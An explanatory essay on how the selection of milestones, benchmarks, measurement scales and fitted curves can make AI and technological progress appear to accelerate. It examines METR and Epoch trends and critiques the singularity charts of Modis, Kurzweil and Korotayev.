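# How the choice of milestones and benchmarks can make AI progress look as if it is accelerating

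## What does it mean to say that progress is accelerating?

A technology progresses when people can do more with it over time, and its progress accelerates when the rate of improvement rises. A technology can improve every year without accelerating, just as a train can travel at a constant speed. Claims that technology in general, or artificial intelligence (AI) in particular, is accelerating usually rest on either milestones or benchmarks. Milestones are events that someone has judged important enough to count as steps of progress. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The choice of milestones or benchmarks can make steady progress look like acceleration, and it can also make real acceleration look like steady progress.

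Forecasts of AI depend on whether progress is steady or accelerating. Two forecasters with the same data can make predictions that are years apart if one extends a straight line and the other a curve. Some developers have also tied safety rules to the pace of progress. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a doubling of that pace can meet a threshold for stronger precautions if automated research is a plausible cause. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has a similar threshold for AI that has made progress accelerate substantially.

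### Growth formulas

Let X be the amount of whatever is growing and t the time in years. Linear growth adds the same amount every year:

X(t) = a + bt

Here a is the starting value and b the yearly addition. With a = 10 and b = 10:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Gain in the year | – | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Multiple of the year before | – | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.20 |

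Exponential growth multiplies X by the same factor every year:

X(t) = a·e^(rt)

The constant r is the growth rate, and the doubling time is about 0.69/r. If X starts at 10 and doubles every year:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
| Gain in the year | – | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 |
| Multiple of the year before | – | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

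Growth is faster than exponential when the yearly multiple itself rises. Many formulas have this property. A simple one is

X(t) = a·2^(t(t+1)/2)

which, again from a start of 10, gives:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 20 | 80 | 640 | 10,240 | 327,680 |
| Gain in the year | – | 10 | 60 | 560 | 9,600 | 317,440 |
| Multiple of the year before | – | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |

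Hyperbolic growth is the special case in which X reaches infinity at a finite date T:

X(t) = C/(T − t)

With the constant C at 60 and T at year 6:

| Year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 60 | infinite |
| Gain in the year | – | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 30 | – |
| Multiple of the year before | – | 1.20 | 1.25 | 1.33 | 1.50 | 2.00 | – |

Each doubling of the hyperbola takes half as long as the one before: three years from 10 to 20, eighteen months from 20 to 40, and nine months from 40 to 80. After five years, the hyperbola has only reached the same value as the straight line, while the exponential curve is more than five times as high. At six years, the hyperbola has no finite value.

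Whether exponential growth counts as acceleration depends on whether growth is measured in absolute or relative terms. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) defines absolute growth as the amount added and relative growth as the percentage added. A rise from 1 to 2 is as fast as a rise from 2 to 3 in absolute terms, and as fast as a rise from 2 to 4 in relative terms. Exponential growth therefore accelerates in absolute terms but is constant in relative terms, while hyperbolic growth accelerates in both. By Thorstad's figures, a quantity that grows by 2 per cent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and one that doubles every two years takes twenty. In a hyperbolic model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, machine intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

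Writers on AI mostly use "progress" to mean relative growth. Anthropic illustrates "double the rate of progress" with a baseline in which computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate produces an 81-fold gain, rather than an 18-fold one, because two years' worth of multiplication happens in one year. The company adds that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double the rate of progress.

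One equation connects most of these shapes. Anders Sandberg, in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, reviews theories of a point at which technological change becomes too fast for human affairs to go on as before, and many of them behave like

X′ = gX^φ

where X′ is the rate at which X grows, g is a constant and φ sets how strongly the existing amount feeds its own growth. With φ = 0 the existing amount makes no difference, and growth is linear. With φ = 1 it is exponential. Any φ above 1 sends X to infinity at a finite date, and φ = 2 gives exactly C/(T − t). There is little room between the exponential and the infinite: Sandberg notes that X′ = (1 + log X)X outruns any exponential yet stays finite at every date, whereas squaring the logarithm in that equation is enough to bring infinity to a finite date.

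Hardly anyone takes the infinity literally. Sandberg treats it as a sign that something missing from the model will take over before T. World population is the standard example of how a hyperbola can fit the past well and still fail to predict what comes next. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted it with a hyperbola that reached infinity in 2026. Population rose steeply from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, but Sandberg dates its departure from the curve to about 1970, and Thorstad cites a projection in which it levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

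### How each shape looks on a plot

On an ordinary plot, equal vertical distances represent equal amounts, so the slope shows absolute growth. On a logarithmic plot, equal vertical distances represent equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100, and the slope shows relative growth. If a curve bends upward on an ordinary plot, the quantity is accelerating in absolute terms, but its percentage growth rate may be rising, constant or falling. If the curve of a growing quantity bends upward on a logarithmic plot, the quantity is accelerating in both senses, because its percentage growth rate is rising and applies to an increasingly large amount.

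On a log-log plot, equal distances along either axis represent equal multiples. The logarithm of a calendar year is meaningless, so the chart-maker has to pick a date and count the years before or after it. If that date is T, the hyperbola X = C/(T − t) becomes a straight line, since log X = log C − log(T − t). Charts of history usually count back from the present, as in the futurist Ray Kurzweil's chart of milestones.

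| Growth | Ordinary plot | Logarithmic plot | Log-log plot, against years left until T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Straight line | Rises and flattens | Levels off near T |
| Exponential | Bends upwards | Straight line | Levels off near T |
| Faster than exponential, but finite | Bends upwards more sharply | Bends upwards | Levels off near T |
| Hyperbolic | Bends upwards, vertical at T | Bends upwards, vertical at T | Straight line |

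The three upward bends on the ordinary plot are hard to tell apart by eye over a short stretch of noisy data, so analysts use logarithms. But a straight line on a log-log plot is a much stronger claim than a straight line on a plot where only the vertical axis is logarithmic, and readers can easily confuse the two if they miss the labels on the horizontal axis.

### Gaps between events and slopes of scores

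In a list of dated events, the gap between one event and the next measures the pace of progress. If milestones arrive 8, 4, 2 and 1 years apart, and each marks an equally large step, progress is accelerating. If the gaps kept halving forever, their total would never exceed 16 years, so infinitely many milestones would arrive before a fixed date, just as a hyperbola grows without limit as it approaches a fixed date.

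Whether progress is accelerating then depends on what counts as a step. Sandberg cites Rescher's law, which holds that first-rate scientific findings accumulate with the logarithm of the investment in research, while second-rate findings may grow in proportion to it. If investment rises exponentially, a historian who lists only first-rate findings will see them arrive at a constant pace, while one who lists second-rate findings from the same science and years may see exponential growth.

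On a benchmark, the frontier is the best score available at a given date, and the rate of progress is its slope, the number of points it gains per year. A trend break is a date when the slope of the fitted trend changes. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, by the research group Epoch AI, places a break in April 2024. After that, the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single figure that the group infers from many benchmarks, rose almost twice as fast as before. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd considers several possible signs of a speed-up, including AI companies' revenue and the price of computing power, and thinks an upward curve in benchmark results would be the clearest.

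### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

A slope measures the rate of progress only if a point gained at the bottom of the scale represents as much progress as a point gained at the top. *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they record.

An ordinal scale records only order. In Stevens's example of mineral hardness, a mineral rated 8 is harder than one rated 7, but the difference need not equal the difference between 3 and 4. Any other numbers that keep the order would work as well. An interval scale, such as degrees Celsius or calendar dates, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero. We can rescale it by multiplying every value by one constant and adding another (x′ = ax + b), as when we convert Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, duration or a count, has equal steps and a true zero.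 "Twice as much" is meaningful only on a ratio scale. A day at 20°C is not twice as warm as a day at 10°C, since the same temperatures are 68°F and 50°F.

Saying that progress is accelerating means comparing the sizes of gains, which requires at least an interval scale. Suppose the best AI model scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four successive years. If the scale is ordinal, only the order of the scores matters, so their squares (1, 4, 9, 16) or square roots (1, 1.41, 1.73, 2) would represent the results equally well. But the original scores show steady progress, the squares show acceleration, and the square roots show a slowdown. This can't happen on an interval scale, because rescaling multiplies every gain by the same factor, so a gain twice as large as another stays twice as large.

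Claims about relative growth require a scale with a true zero, called a ratio scale. A percentage depends on where zero lies, which is why Stevens allowed logarithms only on ratio scales. A straight line on a logarithmic plot is therefore good evidence of exponential growth in a count or a length of time, but poor evidence of it in a score whose zero was chosen for convenience.

*S. S. Stevens Revisited* reproduces Stevens's later table of scales, which lists raw test scores among the examples of ordinal scales. The percentage of benchmark questions that a model answers correctly is a raw score. Sandberg describes how an acceleration could arise from the scale alone. Machine intelligence might rise linearly, as a + bt, while observers perceive something closer to e^(a+bt) because they notice differences near the human level far more than differences below it. They would report a sudden take-off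 even though the rate of progress had stayed constant.

Statisticians disagree about how strictly to apply these classes. Stevens granted that averaging ordinal data often gives useful results, and Velleman and Wilkinson object in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading* that his scheme ignores decades of work in data analysis. These are good reasons not to let the scheme dictate which statistics to use, but they don't justify a claim of acceleration that turns into a slowdown when someone renumbers the scores.

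### Four choices that can create or hide a speed-up

Before fitting a trend line, an analyst has to choose which events or tests to include, what units to score them in, what period to cover, and which models to plot.

Tests from the fields that developers focus on most in training tend to show faster progress than a broader set of tests, and tests that the best models already pass will show no further progress. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports clear acceleration on several measures, with the caveat that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

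Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the choice of unit alone. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, progress is accelerating when measured in hours but steady when measured in doublings.

A trend measured from long before a real speed-up averages the slow years with the fast ones and hides the change, while a trend measured from a lull can show a speed-up that didn't happen. *METR Time Horizons* reports that METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months on the original trend and about every three and a half months among recent models alone. Getting from one-hour tasks to 160-hour tasks, roughly a month of work, takes more than four years at the slower rate and just over two at the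 faster.

The set of models matters as well, because the slope can differ between one company's releases, the frontier, and every model on the market. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate for Anthropic's own models, and at 1.4 times with all developers included. Other versions of METR's analysis gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

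## How did lists of historical events come to point to a singularity?

The best-known evidence for a coming singularity is a set of charts on which major events, from the formation of the galaxy to the Internet, follow one another at ever shorter intervals. Most of these charts derive from one dataset, which the physicist and business forecaster Theodore Modis compiled and Ray Kurzweil made famous. Based on these data, Kurzweil expects technological change to look almost vertical by about 2045, while Modis thinks the pace of change is at its peak and will soon fall.

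### From thirteen lists to 28 milestones

Modis started with twenty milestones from a brainstorming session with colleagues. Critics objected that the choice could be biased, so *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) used twelve lists that other people had drawn up and one that Modis added himself.

| List | Entries | Span |
|---|---|---|
| Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar | 47 | Big Bang to the present |
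| Paul Boyer, biochemist | 25 | Big Bang to the future extinction of humans |
| Modis | 25 | Big Bang to the Internet |
| John Barrow and Joseph Silk | 23 | Big Bang to *Homo sapiens* |
| Phillip Tobias | 23 | Early apes to writing |
| Göran Burenhult | 23 | Early primates to art |
| David Nelson | 22 | Formation of the Earth to modern humans |
| American Museum of Natural History | 20 | Big Bang to Columbus |
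| Symposium at the University of California, Los Angeles | 18 | Formation of the Earth to humans |
| University of Arizona website | 17 | Lifeless Earth to humans |
| Encyclopaedia Britannica | 16 | Oldest fossils to the present |
| Donald Johanson and Blake Edgar | 14 | Early hominids to *Homo sapiens* |
| Jean Heidmann | 12 | Big Bang to Galileo |

The lists include few recent events. Sagan put modern science and space flight in a single entry dated to the present, and the last past event on Boyer's list is a century old. Only Modis's own list has one entry for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy (50 years before 2000) and another for the Internet (5 years before).

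Modis then merged the lists by plotting all the dates (302 by his count, though the printed lists contain 285) in a histogram whose time bins widen towards the past. He set the bins so that each contained one cluster of events, and used the peak of each cluster as the date of one of 28 "canonical milestones". Because these dates are averages, they can differ from the dates of the actual events. For example, the milestone that includes the extinction of the dinosaurs is dated 54.6 million years ago, about ten million years too late.

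The next step was to work out how much complexity each milestone had added to the world. Nobody has an agreed way to measure complexity, so Modis defined a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He also assumed that all 28 are equally important, on the grounds that each belongs among the most important events of all time. The complexity that a milestone adds is then

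ΔC = I/ΔT

where I is the shared importance and ΔT is the number of years to the next milestone. With I set at 1, the industrial revolution scores 1/125, or 0.008, because modern physics followed it 125 years later. Modern physics scores 1/50, or 0.02, because DNA and the transistor came after another 50 years. The latest milestone has no score until the next one arrives, so 28 milestones give 27 values.

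Modis calculated "complexity" as the inverse of the gap between milestones and had no separate measurement of it. A rising complexity curve is therefore the same finding as a shrinking gap, and both depend on the assumption that every milestone is an equally large step.

### Kurzweil's charts

Kurzweil popularized the idea in his book *The Singularity Is Near*. Its first chapter, *The Six Epochs* (2005), contains two charts called "Countdown to Singularity", which plot the age of each event against the time to the next one. The events lie close to a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. The plotted intervals shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

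Kurzweil chose the events in these two charts rather than using Modis's data. The online notes to *Countdown to Singularity* give separate sources for the events, mostly papers on fossils and human evolution. Kurzweil argued that the straight line did not depend on his choice of events, and supported the claim with two more charts, one overlaying fifteen lists of key events and the other showing Modis's canonical milestones.

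Accounts of this work mention thirteen, fourteen or fifteen lists. Thirteen went into the canonical milestones. The fourteenth is a list by Richard Coren, which a reviewer of the 2002 article mentioned to Modis and Modis analysed separately as a check. Kurzweil reached fifteen by adding a list that Modis had published in 2003, but Modis (2006), in *The Singularity Myth*, points out that this list is an average of thirteen of the others. Without Modis's own two lists, thirteen remain, namely twelve of the original lists and Coren's.

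Kurzweil calls the trend exponential and says the "paradigm-shift rate" doubles about every decade. He also accepts that growth rates will stay finite, however extreme they become. But a straight line on a log-log plot like his indicates hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date.

### One hyperbola for two lists

At about the same time, the Moscow physicist Alexander Panov, unaware of Modis's work, was compiling a list of twenty "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the collapse of the communist bloc in 1991. Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow researcher who studies long-run social change, compared the two series in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018). He used 27 of Modis's milestones, starting with the formation of the Milky Way.

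Modis's and Panov's lists share no sources, and most of Panov's sources were Russian. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis lists ten milestones and Panov lists seven. The origin of life is the only event with the same name and date in both lists.

Korotayev divided one year by each gap to get a rate in milestones per year, which is the same number as Modis's complexity with I set at 1. He then looked for the end date T that let a curve of the form

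y = C/(T − t)^β

fit the rates best. If β is 1, the curve is a plain hyperbola. Korotayev set the results beside von Foerster's 1960 equation for world population:

| Series | What y measures | C | β | T | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modis, as charted by Kurzweil | Milestones per year | 2.054 | 1.003 | 2029 | 0.9989 |
| Panov | Milestones per year | 1.886 | 1.01 | 2027 | 0.9991 |
| Von Foerster | World population, in millions | about 215,000 | 0.99 | 2026.87 | 0.996 |

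R² is the share of the variation in the data that a curve accounts for, and 1 is a perfect fit. The population R² of 0.996 is for a rounded version of the equation, with β = 1 and T = 2027, over the years 1000 to 1970.

If C is 2 and β is 1, the gap after each milestone is half the time left until T. The industrial revolution, which Modis dates to 1775, came 254 years before 2029, so the next milestone should have followed about 127 years later, and it followed after 125. Korotayev gives similar examples. The formula implies about one milestone per century around 1829, one per thousand years around 29 CE, and one per billion years two billion years ago.

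An R² of 0.999 makes the fit look closer than it is. The fastest rate in Modis's series is more than a hundred million times the slowest, so even a large error in a single gap barely lowers R². For example, the formula gives a gap of 102 million years after the first mammals, 210 million years ago, but the gap in the list is 71 million years.

The end date is also much less certain than the overall shape. Moving it by twenty years makes no visible difference to a gap of a million years, so the last few milestones almost entirely determine it. Panov used essentially the same list but another method, and put the singularity in 2004, 23 years before Korotayev's date.

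Korotayev had doubted both lists and still had many complaints about the events chosen and their dates. He was persuaded because two people with different sources had produced almost the same equation. In a later version of the study, *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, he calls the similarity striking and infers that a simple law has governed the evolution of complexity on Earth for billions of years. The independent sources rule out copying, but both authors may still have spaced their events in the same way out of habit.

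The comparison with population led Korotayev to reject Kurzweil's forecast. Von Foerster's equation gives more than 30 billion people for 2020, roughly four times the actual number. Population stopped following the hyperbola half a century before the singular date and has since followed something closer to an S-curve. Korotayev expects the milestones to do the same. He takes the singular date to mark the approximate end of a long acceleration, and sees no reason to expect technology to speed up by several orders of magnitude around 2029. He thinks the slowdown has already begun.

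The milestones can't confirm that last point, because Modis's series stops in 1995 and Panov's in 1991. Korotayev relies on population, world economic output, and other researchers' studies of slowing innovation. These may be good evidence of a slowdown, but they apply to the milestones only if all the curves describe one process.

### The S-shaped reading

Modis also expects a slowdown, but he reached that view in 2002 by fitting a different curve. A logistic curve starts out like an exponential, is steepest halfway up, and then flattens towards a ceiling:

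f(x) = M/(1 + e^(−α(x − x₀)))

Here M is the ceiling, α sets the steepness and x₀ is the midpoint. Modis applied this curve to cumulative complexity. The complexity each milestone adds corresponds to the curve's slope, which rises and falls in a bell shape that peaks at x₀.

Modis used each milestone's number (1, 2, 3 and so on) as x, instead of its date. The resulting curve is exponential in milestone number but hyperbolic in calendar time, which is why Modis and Kurzweil can call a trend exponential when Korotayev calls it hyperbolic. In Modis's exponential fit, each milestone adds about 2.13 times as much complexity as the one before, so each gap is shorter by the same factor. The first gap after the Internet would last 13.4 years, and all later gaps together would last about 12. Counting from 1995, infinitely many milestones would therefore arrive by about 2020.

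The logistic and the exponential are nearly identical over most of history and differ only at the end, as *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* shows. The published parameters imply these gaps, in years:

| Gap that began with | Modis's dates | Exponential | Korotayev's hyperbola | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern physics (1900) | 50 | 61 | 63 | 62 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy (1950) | 45 | 29 | 38 | 42 |
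| Internet (1995) | Unknown in 2002 | 13 | 17 | 38 |

Modis preferred the logistic, whose peak falls at milestone 27.89, or about 1990. He gave it a confidence level of 70 per cent and the exponential 30 per cent, but this advantage was small, because statisticians would not normally reject a curve at 30 per cent. Four years later, he wrote that the uncertainties were too great to take either fit seriously. *Potential Nested Accelerating Returns Logistic Growth in Big History* notes that the same points could be the first half of a logistic curve or the approach to a singularity.

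Most of the difference between the fits comes from the 45-year gap between 1950 and 1995, two dates that come only from Modis's list. Kurzweil's chart includes the personal computer as a separate event in that interval. Adding it to Modis's series would split the gap in two and largely remove the case for a peak around 1990.

Modis therefore also argues from theory. He holds that every real growth process eventually meets a limit, so nothing in nature grows exponentially forever. He also compares society to cream stirred into coffee. The cup is easy to describe before stirring and after the liquids have mixed completely, but hardest to describe in between, when it is full of swirls. By this analogy, society's complexity should rise and then fall.

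That argument makes an eventual decline plausible, but it doesn't show when the peak occurs. Modis dates the peak from the symmetry of the logistic curve, and in 2002 he even concluded from that symmetry that the universe is about halfway through its life.

### Who decides whether a milestone has occurred?

The two curves made different forecasts, so time could test them. Modis's later update to *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* reports that the exponential implied milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, and that none appeared. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, an article first published in 2022, adds 2020 and 2021 to the missed dates. The logistic forecast put the next milestone at about 2033 and the one after at about 2078. (The 2002 article had given 2038 for the first, because Modis then counted the 38 years from 2000 instead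 of from the Internet in 1995.)

If five milestones in a row really failed to occur when the exponential predicted them, the exponential is wrong. But Modis was the only judge of whether they had occurred. He had built the original series by merging many people's lists, but he tested its predictions against his own impression that nothing since 1995 compared with the Internet, DNA or nuclear energy. He recalls being told that Facebook belonged on the list because it was as important as the Internet. A supporter of the exponential could also nominate the smartphone or gene editing, and no rule written down in 2002 would settle whether they qualify.

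*Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025), in the journal *Complexity*, counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as a milestone comparable to the Internet. The update had suggested that a cluster of advances including AI might form the milestone expected around 2033, so by Modis's reckoning it came about ten years early.

The 2025 article uses a new list of 128 events, which covers only the human past and starts with the domestication of fire 700,000 years ago. To compile it, Modis emailed more than 100 Nobel laureates. The events come mainly from Sagan, Boyer, a list that Modis drew up with the neuroscientist Eric Schwartz, and 25 suggestions by ChatGPT that Modis checked and edited. Four other scientists proposed one or two events each. Modis merged the events into 14 milestones, the last two being the Internet and AI.

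The new bell curve fits well, with an R² of 0.98 or slightly more. It puts the next milestone in 2050 or 2052 and the one after between 2085 and 2092. Modis takes this as support for his earlier conclusion that complexity has peaked. But AI arrived 28 years after the Internet, which falls between the 2002 forecasts of 13 years for the exponential and 38 for the logistic. The gap between milestones also shrank again, from about 45 years to 28, although the logistic had predicted that the pace would level off. The new fit accommodates this by moving the peak from just before the Internet, where the 2002 fit put it, to about three-quarters of the way from the Internet to AI.

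The choice of date matters as much as the choice of event. Modis dates a milestone from when society began to feel its impact, a reasonable rule that gives 2023 for AI. Dating AI from 2012, when deep learning began to win image-recognition contests, would give a gap of 17 years, exactly what Korotayev's hyperbola implies.

In *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) keeps the forecast of about 2050 and suggests that bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing could make up the next cluster. He now calls the milestone method a heuristic, not a precise measure. Under his formula, AI has no complexity score until the next milestone arrives. If someone recognises one in the 2030s, AI's score will rise and the peak may have to move again.

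## Could the curve come from the way the lists are drawn up?

In the lists by Modis and Panov, the gaps between events shrink roughly in proportion to the time left until a date near our own. History may have sped up this way. But a compiler who leaves out a share of events that grows at a certain rate with their age would get the same pattern even if history had never sped up.

### A steady history and a forgetful compiler

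Suppose that important events happen at a constant rate of λ per year. A compiler keeps an event of age τ (one that happened τ years ago) with probability c/τ, where c is a constant, so an event twice as old is half as likely to make the list. The rule can only apply to ages above c, because no probability exceeds 1. The density of kept events, in events per year, is then

λ · c/τ = k/τ

with k = λc. Integrating this density from age a to a greater age b gives the expected number of kept events between them:

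N = k · ln(b/a)

Only the ratio of the two ages matters. The compiler keeps as many events from the period between 100 and 200 years ago as from the period between one and two billion years ago. Around age τ there is one kept event every τ/k years or so, which means that

gap ≈ τ/k, and log(gap) ≈ log τ − log k

On a log-log plot of gap against age, this is a straight line with a slope of 1. Kurzweil's charts use the same axes.

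In the simplest example, the compiler keeps one event each time the age halves:

| Age of event (years) | 1,600 | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to next event (years) | 800 | 400 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 25 | – |

Every gap is exactly half the age of the milestone before it. (The formula τ/k is a little off for a list this sparse. With one event per halving, k is about 1.44, so the formula would give a gap of 0.69τ.) The rate of milestones, one divided by the gap, is 2/τ. This is the hyperbola Korotayev found, with C = 2 and β = 1, except that the end date T is the day the compiler drew up the list.

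Real choices would be less regular. If chance decides which events the compiler keeps, with k still at 1.44, about six in seven gaps are between a tenth of the event's age and its full age. Even with that much scatter, the points still look like a line on a chart that covers nine powers of ten.

If events happened at a steady rate and the chance that the compiler lists an event falls with its age τ as 1/τ^p, the line has slope p. A compiler with no bias towards recent events would therefore get a flat line. The list shows only the product of the rate at which events happened and the chance that each was listed. Steady events whose chance of being listed falls as 1/τ would give the same chart as events that really accelerated as 1/τ and were listed by an impartial compiler. A mixture in which each factor varies as 1/√τ would also give that chart.

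It is hard to believe that the curve comes entirely from the way the lists are drawn up. If it did, events as important as the Internet would have been as frequent among bacteria two billion years ago as they are now. It is still unclear how much of the slope comes from the events themselves and how much from the compilers' choices.

### The critics of 2006

Several writers made versions of this argument within a year of Kurzweil's book. A blog post, *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006), came closest to the derivation above. It starts with a compiler who wants to cover a very long period and still include recent events that matter to the reader. Compilers usually do this by using a logarithmic timeline, with ticks at 10, 100 and 1,000 years ago. If they then spread events evenly along it, each event's age is a constant multiple of the next one's, and the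 gaps are proportional to age. According to the post, someone in 1600 would have listed as many momentous events for the preceding century as we would for the twentieth, while a modern compiler reduces that earlier century to "the Reformation".

The blogger also tests the proportionality on Modis's data and gets an R² of 0.7. Korotayev gets 0.999 on nearly the same data, but the two figures aren't comparable because the blogger fitted the gaps and Korotayev fitted the rates.

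In an earlier post, the same blogger had proposed a rival explanation for the last two thousand years, that breakthroughs occur at a constant rate of two per century per billion people. At that rate, a world of 300 million people produces one breakthrough about every 170 years, and a world of six billion produces one about every eight. Breakthroughs would then really have become more frequent, because there were more people to make them. The blogger suspected that population growth was the main cause over this period but did not try to separate the two effects.

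In *A Cute Gimmick*, Timothy Lee (2006) attributes the bias to ignorance as much as taste. He could name only about a dozen events between the years 0 and 1000, though more than that happened. He also notes that Kurzweil's chart combines the telephone, electricity and radio into one event. If they were listed separately, about 15 years apart, they would not fit the line. The bias therefore affects how compilers group events as well as which ones they remember.

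The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber raised this possibility about his own list in *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History* (2006). He had matched the main chapters of history to a series of dates that approach 2040, each half as far from it as the one before. The series starts about 41,000 years before 2040 (2⁹ lifetimes of 80 years), with modern humans leaving Africa, and reaches the personal computer and the Web 40 years before it. He warned readers that, because he was born in 1963 and wanted to live to see the final date, he might have picked patterns to suit that wish.

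Schmidhuber's explanation is that people and societies give equal amounts of memory to ever longer stretches of the past. Events between two and four lifetimes ago get about as much space as events between four and eight lifetimes ago. This is the k/τ rule, and it would make the bias a general feature of memory, not just a habit of people who compile lists. Schmidhuber also mentions another form of decay, in which everything older than n years shares an amount of memory proportional to 1/n. The density of remembered events would then fall as 1/τ², giving a line with a slope of 2, whereas the slopes that Korotayev fitted are close to 1. In a 2012 update, Schmidhuber still left open whether the pattern was a by-product of memory.

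Kevin Kelly argues in *The Singularity Is Always Near* that the chart's end date depends on when the chart is drawn. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn it in 1800, he says, it would have shown a singularity in 1800. Twenty years after publishing the essay, Kelly reposted it with a note saying that the singularity will always seem about to happen but never come.

Kelly argues partly that an exponential curve looks almost vertical at the right-hand edge of an ordinary plot, wherever the plot stops. Extending the plot by ten years flattens the part that looked vertical. This is a good reason not to read a turning point into an exponential, but it doesn't apply to a hyperbola, whose end date is a property of the curve and doesn't change when the plot is extended. Kelly treats Kurzweil's line as exponential, so the essay doesn't address Korotayev's later, stronger claim.

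### Does the chart plot a quantity against itself?

A broader objection is that the straight line is mathematically trivial. The gap after an event is the event's age minus the age of the next event, so both axes depend on the event's age. Kelly comes close to this view when saying that any log-log graph will show a singularity at time zero.

The objection as stated is wrong, because a list of events with a steady or slowing pace would look steady or slowing on the chart. Events exactly 100 years apart give a horizontal line, since the gap is 100 years at every age. Events at ages 1600, 1575, 1525, 1425, 1225, 825 and 25 have gaps that double from 25 to 800 years, so the line slopes the other way.

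A weaker version of the claim is right. The gap between two past events can't be longer than the age of the earlier one, so no point can lie above the diagonal where gap equals age. The gap after a billion-year-old event can be any length up to a billion years, but the gap after a 50-year-old event can't exceed 50 years. If a compiler picks a few events from every scale, from billions of years down to decades, most of the points have to lie in a band just below the diagonal. The straight line therefore mainly reflects the decision to include events from every scale.

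### Drum's extension and Kurzweil's replies

The blogger Kevin Drum found Kurzweil's forecast of intelligent machines convincing but objected to the chart because it stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In *The Singularity*, a September 2005 piece in Washington Monthly, Drum extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should by then have been arriving about a week apart.

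Kurzweil replied by email that it isn't valid to extend a log-log plot, because a logarithmic axis of years before the present can't show future dates. He said a trend can be extended only on a plot with an ordinary time axis, and only after checking that the technology won't run into a limit. The log-log chart was meant to show that change had accelerated in the past. Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, repeated the point to Kelly and called Drum's extension "utterly invalid". Kurzweil offered another chart from the book as one that readers could extend. It shows how quickly technologies such as the telephone and television reached mass use.

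Kurzweil is right that the axis cannot show the future, since it runs from ten years ago to one year ago to a tenth of a year ago and never gets past the present. But Drum stopped at the previous month, and the thirty missing years were all in the past. If the gaps between milestones are proportional to their age, that should hold for those years too, yet great inventions never arrived weekly in that period.

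Drum's result refutes a hyperbola that ends in the present, but not one that ends later. With C = 2 and an end date of 2029, the gap in 2005 would be twelve years. The week-long gap arises because Kurzweil counts back from the present, which makes the present the line's end date.

Modis reached the similarly absurd result that, if the accelerating pattern continued, 2025 alone would have brought more milestones than the whole twentieth century. Kurzweil's objection to log-log plots doesn't apply to this result, because Modis counted milestones per calendar year.

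Selection by age undermines the remaining claim, that the chart shows past acceleration, because the same line can appear without any acceleration. Lee thought Drum's extension was a little unfair but that it exposed the main problem, which is that a chart called "Countdown to Singularity" suggests the present is special. The chart of adoption times is better evidence, since anyone can check how many years a technology took to reach a given share of the public. But someone still chose the technologies, and the chart measures how fast people adopt inventions, not how fast inventions appear.

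### How much does it matter that the lists agree?

Kurzweil answered the charge of selection by overlaying fifteen lists, and Korotayev answered it by arguing that Modis and Panov had worked from entirely different sources. Combining many lists helps to cancel the compilers' individual biases, but not a bias they all share. Schmidhuber points out that Kurzweil's historians are all contemporary, and Modis and Panov published within about a year of each other. We would therefore expect the lists to agree whether the acceleration is real or the compilers share a bias.

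Modis's way of merging lists could have added to the effect. His histogram had wider bins for older periods, so two events a few thousand years apart could be separate milestones in recent history but not in the age of the dinosaurs. In addition, three of his thirteen lists begin with primates, apes or hominids, so he had more material for the last few tens of millions of years than for earlier periods.

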